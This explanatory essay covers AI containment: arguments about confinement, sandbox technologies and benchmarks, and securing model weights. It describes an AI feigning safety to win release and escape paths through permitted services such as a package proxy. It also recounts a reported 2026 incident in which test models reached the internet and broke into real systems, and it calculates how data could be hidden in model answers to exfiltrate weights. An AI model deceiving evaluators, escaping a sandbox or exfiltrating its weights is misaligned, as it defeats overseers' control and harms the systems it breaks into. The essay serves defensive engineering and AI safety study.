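A stronger argument against containment, which needs no theorem, is that an AI might think much faster than the people confining it. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that speed, an AI that took an hour to answer a question would have had the equivalent of about 114 years to think about it. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil considers intelligence "inherently impossible to control".

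Babcock and colleagues quote both men and agree that containment is not a long-term solution. They want to use it for testing while developers work on AIs that have learned what people value and don't resist correction, and so wouldn't need a container. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

Yampolskiy's position is less clear. Alfonseca and colleagues quote him as writing in his earlier paper that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances". That would make the container permanent, the use against which Vinge's argument is strongest. But the 2017 guidelines, which he co-wrote, describe the container as temporary.

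The length of containment matters because small risks add up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a contained AI has a 1% chance of escaping each month. The chance that it is still contained is 0.99³, or about 97%, after a three-month test, and 0.99¹²⁰, or about 30%, after ten years. The monthly risk would probably also rise as the AI learned more about its container and its guards grew used to it.

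Three months are useful only if the tests can distinguish a safe AI from one that is pretending to be safe. An AI trying to get out can behave well until somebody releases it, even if it can't tamper with the tests. Babcock and colleagues suggest keeping an AI in a virtual world with few clues about the real one, so that it can't work out its situation. This would be very difficult with a model already trained on much of the web.

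The developers may also open the container themselves. Babcock and colleagues mention the risk that an employee might release the AI for ideological reasons. A company might connect it to the internet because customers will pay for an AI that can do more. Even if one company keeps its AI contained, a competitor may still release a similar one.

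## How are AI systems isolated today, and how well?

Developers mostly contain AI models with the tools engineers use for any untrusted program, and often only during tests. These tools are meant for agents that might delete the wrong files, follow a stranger's instructions, or try to break out because the test requires it, rather than for a superintelligence.

### Tools, host and network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives away the software it uses for this. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes:

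- *Tooling* is which tools the model may use, and whether it can run code at all.
- *Host* is how well the sandbox keeps the model's code away from the computer it runs on.
- *Network* is which other systems the code can reach, including the internet.

Suppose the photography club lets an AI agent rewrite its gallery software. The agent can edit the code and run tests, but it can't open the club's mail (tooling). Its commands run in a sandbox, separate from the members' pictures (host). It can download code libraries but can't connect to anything else (network).

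The model runs on different machines from the sandbox, so an agent that breaks out doesn't bring a copy of the model with it. UK AISI's testing program, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox, sends in each command that the model asks for, and passes the output back. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also keeps the credentials for using the model outside the sandbox, so the agent's code can't steal them.

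Output from the sandbox is still untrusted input. UK AISI expects that a sandboxed agent might one day use this output to attack Inspect, and says it is considering defences.

A setting on one axis can undo a setting on another. Some AI companies offer models with a built-in web search that runs on the company's computers, so a sandbox with no network connection doesn't restrict it. Under METR's strict setting, researchers have to ask for such tools explicitly, as they do for internet access or a graphics processor.

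### Containers, user-space kernels and small virtual machines

On the host axis, sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the computer they run on. A program requests files, memory or a network connection from the kernel by making *system calls*, and each type of sandbox handles these calls differently.

A **container** gives a program its own view of files and running programs, but shares the host's kernel. The program's system calls go straight to that kernel, so a flaw in any part of the kernel that the program can reach may let it escape.

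A **user-space kernel** is a program that sits between the isolated program and the host's kernel. The best known is Google's gVisor, which handles most system calls itself and uses a smaller set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker usually has to take over gVisor before attacking the host's kernel.

A **small virtual machine**, or microVM, has its own kernel. It shares the hardware, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, and a *monitor*, the program on the host that imitates a disk and a network card. Code that takes over the inner kernel must still exploit a flaw in one of the shared parts to get out of the virtual machine. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports that Amazon runs customers' code this way, using a monitor called Firecracker.

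Stronger isolation doesn't always take longer to start. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, give start-up times of roughly 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container, compared with 6 for their own tool. They have an interest in how their tool compares, and it shares the host's kernel without trying to protect against flaws in it. But the delay matters to programmers because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 40 commands a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would take 12 seconds of every minute. Keeping one sandbox open avoids the wait, but then whatever one command leaves behind can affect the next, as when one decoder handled Ana's picture and then Ben's.

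In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of 68 people who used AI coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through a start-up community, a university course and his own contacts, and he treats the result as anecdotal.

### Five products compared

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured five sandbox products on one Linux machine, each with its default settings. The study is a preprint, so other researchers may not have checked it yet.

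To measure how much each product relies on the host, they ran a trivial command 100 times in each sandbox and counted the different system calls that reached the host's kernel. They also looked for a filter that limits which calls the isolating software can make. They tried 14 functions of the kind used in past break-outs and counted how many of them code inside the sandbox could reach. Finally, they checked how long each product had gone without updating the isolating software it is built on.

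| Product | Type | Different calls seen | Calls the filter allows | Risky functions reachable, of 14 | Age of the isolating software's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | Small virtual machine | 5 | Not established | 12 | Over 471 days |
| E2B, self-hosted | Small virtual machine | 13 | 55 | 7 | 399 days |
| Microsandbox | Small virtual machine | 22 | No filter | 11 | Updated every 1–3 months |
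| gVisor | User-space kernel | 33 | 84 | 5 | 0 days |
| Daytona | Container | 57 | No filter | 11 | Current by default |

Arrakis made the fewest kinds of call, so ranking the products on that measure alone would have put it first, but it had the most reachable risky functions. gVisor had the fewest, though it ranked fourth on kinds of call.

The columns differ because they measure different things. The calls seen are those the isolating software needs in normal operation. The filter shows which calls an attacker could still make to the host after taking over that software, which is a better guide to the worst case. The 14 functions are those that code can reach before it has compromised anything.

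None of these columns measures the chance of a break-out. Andronchik and Lokhmakov stress that a reachable function isn't necessarily exploitable. The probes for the 14 functions ran inside the sandboxes, so in a small virtual machine many of them presumably reached the virtual machine's own kernel rather than the host's. A container shares the host's kernel, so reaching 11 functions there is probably worse than reaching 12 in Arrakis.

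A short list of allowed calls doesn't guarantee few flaws either. E2B had the tightest filter, but the Firecracker monitor it uses had two published flaws in two years, and both could have let code affect the host. gVisor had three in the same period, but none could have done that. Microsandbox's monitor had none, but it seems to have had little scrutiny. Its developers have no public programme of *fuzzing* (feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail), and Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of no academic study of it, so they left it out of that ranking.

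The last column is the easiest for a buyer to act on. Developers of the isolation software nearly always released a fix by the day they announced a flaw. The delays came from products built on that software, which kept using an old version, as the club did with its pinned libraries. Arrakis uses a type of isolation that should be stronger than Daytona's, but it had gone at least 90 days without the fix for one critical flaw, while Daytona's users were getting their fixes.

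Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine the columns into one score. As with attack-surface totals, the right weights depend on what the buyer fears. For example, their separate count of leaks found that code inside Daytona could read 10 identifying facts about the host, such as its disk serial numbers, compared with two in gVisor, one in Arrakis and none in the other two. These leaks matter if an attacker could use them to plan the next step, but much less if the host is a rented machine with nothing else on it.

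A buyer can start from a claim, such as "the agent can't reach our other servers", and list everything it depends on. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) argues that a claim is only as well supported as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. By that rule, a low count of system calls can't make up for a year without updates or a careless network rule.

The figures also describe the systems only as they were in May 2026. Prasakis notes that Daytona's code has been private since June, so outsiders cannot repeat those tests on newer versions.

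### A way out through a permitted service

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured the boundary between a sandbox and its host. They left out attacks on the systems that manage sandboxes, and their counts don't cover the services a sandbox may use over the network.

An agent that writes software needs code libraries. The club could block its agent from the internet and let it fetch them from a package service on the club's own network. The permissions would look like this:

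```
sandbox          →  internet          blocked
sandbox          →  package service   allowed
package service  →  internet          allowed
```

The first line is true, and a test from inside the sandbox would confirm it. But the other two lines together describe a path out. If code in the sandbox takes control of the package service, it can use the service's connection. Unlike a transitive dependency, which brings a stranger's code into the club, this path lets the club's untrusted agent reach strangers.

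In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through an internal package service, the only network access the test allowed, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also broke into real systems during tests.

To find such paths, the administrator has to list every service the sandbox can use, then everything those services can connect to, and continue until nothing new appears. The package service connects to the internet. A service that collects the agent's logs may lead to her browser, where she reads them. The list can grow quickly, because people usually set up shared services for trusted users and give those services wide access.

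An *allowlist*, a list of the only destinations the sandbox may contact, is still worth having. Under strict isolation, METR's system requires the exact name of each host and refuses patterns such as "*.example.com", which could include machines nobody had considered. Wang and Zheng point out that even an exact address can be too broad, because the same address may serve both a company the agent needs and somebody hostile. A stricter rule specifies which pages the agent may request and whether it may send anything to them. But to check this on an encrypted connection, the sandbox has to decrypt the traffic, so the checking program becomes another trusted part that parses outside data.

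### Live services and fixed copies

The club could remove the third line of the diagram by downloading the libraries once, checking them, and putting them on a machine with no outside connection.

The word "cache" can refer to either a live service or a fixed copy. A cache that fetches whatever it lacks is a live service that stores what it fetches, so it still provides a path to the internet. A fixed copy returns an error when the agent asks for something it doesn't have. The fixed copy's software may also have flaws, but an agent that takes it over gains no connection to the outside. The agent may still be able to reach other agents that use the same machine, so a read-only copy for each sandbox is safer.

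Researchers who use a fixed copy have to guess which libraries and documents the agents will need, and keep the copy up to date. If 20 out of 400 test tasks need a missing library, the model fails 5% of the test for reasons unrelated to its ability. Researchers can find those tasks by having a person solve each one using only the fixed copy, but this is slow. Some abilities, such as booking a real flight or following today's news, can't be tested with a fixed copy at all because they require the live web.

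In exchange, every model gets the same materials, so results from March can be compared with results from September. On the live web, a page may change or someone may publish the answers between tests.

A sensible compromise is to choose between a fixed copy and live access according to the task. Tests of whether a model can break into computers need the fixed copy most, because they encourage the behaviour that makes a live service dangerous, and they often run the model without the safeguards that its public version has. A test of whether a model can summarise web pages gives it less reason to attack anything, and needs the live web more.

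### What developers have changed

OpenAI describes a similar division in its technical report on the July incident. It says technical controls now stop high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another system. Such work may use only a service that supplies cached internet content. Other research may use that service to fetch live pages, but only case by case.

The other changes apply ideas from older security engineering:

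- High-risk code has to run in virtual machines.
- Two separate sets of network controls surround it, one at the sandbox and one across the whole group of machines.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still use.
- Code inside the sandbox, or a service that it has taken over, should no longer be able to change the network rules that confine it.

The report also says that the new design assumes an attacker may already control one program, service or machine, including through a flaw nobody knew about. This is a better starting point than assuming that nothing can escape a sandbox.

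OpenAI is also relying more on detection. Other AI models read the tested model's reasoning and actions and look for signs of an escape. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. Staff are supposed to stop the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into another company's systems.

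These are a company's statements about its own repairs, and several describe unfinished work. It is also easier to claim that a monitor would have caught something once everyone knows what to look for. Reading a model's reasoning works only while the model writes its plans down honestly. The network changes don't depend on that, so they deserve more confidence if somebody keeps testing them. OpenAI says it is building tools that use its own models for this testing.

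### Keeping the weights in

A sandbox confines what a model does, but the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, need a different kind of protection. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't recall the copy or switch it off. The usual worry is that a person will steal the weights, but an AI trying to run somewhere its developers couldn't reach would also have to copy them out.

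In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which describes 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. The report also defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker each should probably stop.

| Level | The attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
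| 1 | An amateur | One person for days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Ten people for months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | A hundred people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on an operation of the highest priority | A thousand people for years, up to $1 billion |

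Each level pairs a threat model with a set of recommended defences. The early steps are familiar, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access. RAND also recommended enclaves, which several academic teams have since broken with cheap devices. Nobody could achieve Level 5 when RAND made its recommendations.

The levels may also have shifted since 2024, because they are defined by how many people and how much money an attacker has. If one person with an AI that finds software flaws can now do the work of ten, a defence built for level 2 will face attacks that used to require a level 3 attacker.

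Several organisations have used the levels or written their own versions:

- In February 2025 Google DeepMind's revised safety framework recommended levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were.
- In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, with more than 100 separate controls. It aimed to stop most non-state attackers, and said that sophisticated insiders and the most capable states were outside that goal.
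- A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked for level 3. The final version of July 2025 instead lists the attackers a developer must plan for, including outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders.
- A group of specialists called the SL5 Task Force has since published draft recommendations for level 5.

A company that adopts a security level as a goal may not have reached it. Outsiders can rarely check, because publishing the company's defences in detail would help attackers.

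### How long a terabyte takes to leave

One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. This is practical because those computers' legitimate outputs are mostly small.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. At 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a good home connection, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours, so a theft that started on Friday evening would finish before anyone came back to work. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days.

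The slower limit gives the defenders three months to notice the theft, though it doesn't stop it. A thief cut off after a month would have about a third of the file, which is probably not much use. But the limit helps very little if nobody is watching. OpenAI says it now monitors even its approved connections for stolen data and unusual volumes of traffic.

The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes. If 100 machines may each send 1 megabit per second, the theft again takes 22 hours. The limit doesn't apply to a terabyte drive that someone carries out. A thief might also accept a less precise copy of the weights at a quarter of the size, which would take about 23 days to send at 1 megabit per second.

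Small secrets get almost no protection. A 10-megabyte document explaining how the company trained the model could be sent out in 80 seconds at the slower rate. That document could be worth more than the weights to a competitor with its own data centres.

### What a data centre can't give up

A data centre with many users can't send them all answers under a total limit of 1 megabit per second. If a model writes 50 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user, at about 4 bytes per token, each user needs 1,600 bits per second. The limit would then allow only 625 people to use the model at once. Answers for 100,000 simultaneous users would need 160 megabits per second, enough to carry a terabyte in about 14 hours.

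The operator can handle the answers separately. The machines that hold the weights would send text to a gateway, which would pass on only answers of a reasonable length to users who asked for them. The 1-megabit limit would then apply to everything else.

A thief who controlled the machines behind the gateway could still hide data in the answers. Using 1% of the traffic, they could send out a terabyte in about 58 days, but they would also need accounts to receive those answers. A hundred accounts receiving nothing but stolen data day and night would take about 19 months to collect a terabyte, and a limit on each account's use would make it take longer.

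The operator can also rerun a sample of the requests on separate machines and check that the model would have given those answers. In a 2025 study, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several freely available models. With the largest, their check cut the amount of data a thief could hide in the answers by a factor of more than 200. But the checking machines also need a copy of the weights, so they need the same protection.

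The answers are only one of the connections that such a data centre has:

| Connection | Can the operator give it up? | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests and the model's answers | No | A gateway that passes only text, with limits for each account |
| New versions of the model | No, but they are rare | A one-way link that only lets data in |
| Software fixes and replacement parts | No | Checked copies, and old disks destroyed on site |
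| Reports on faults and suspicious activity | No, because staff have to see them | A fixed format and a low rate |
| Staff access to the raw weights | Mostly | Approval by two people for each exception |
| General internet access from the machines with the weights | Yes | Block it, including paths through other services |

The first row depends on what the company sells. A one-megabyte picture contains as much data as 83 minutes of text at the rate above, so a service that makes pictures or video needs far more bandwidth and gives a thief more room to hide data.

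A data centre that only trains models doesn't need that row. A company could keep its newest model there and move it to a connected data centre only when the model goes on sale. But the company's researchers will want to test the model before then, and many of those tests involve giving it tools, packages and a network.
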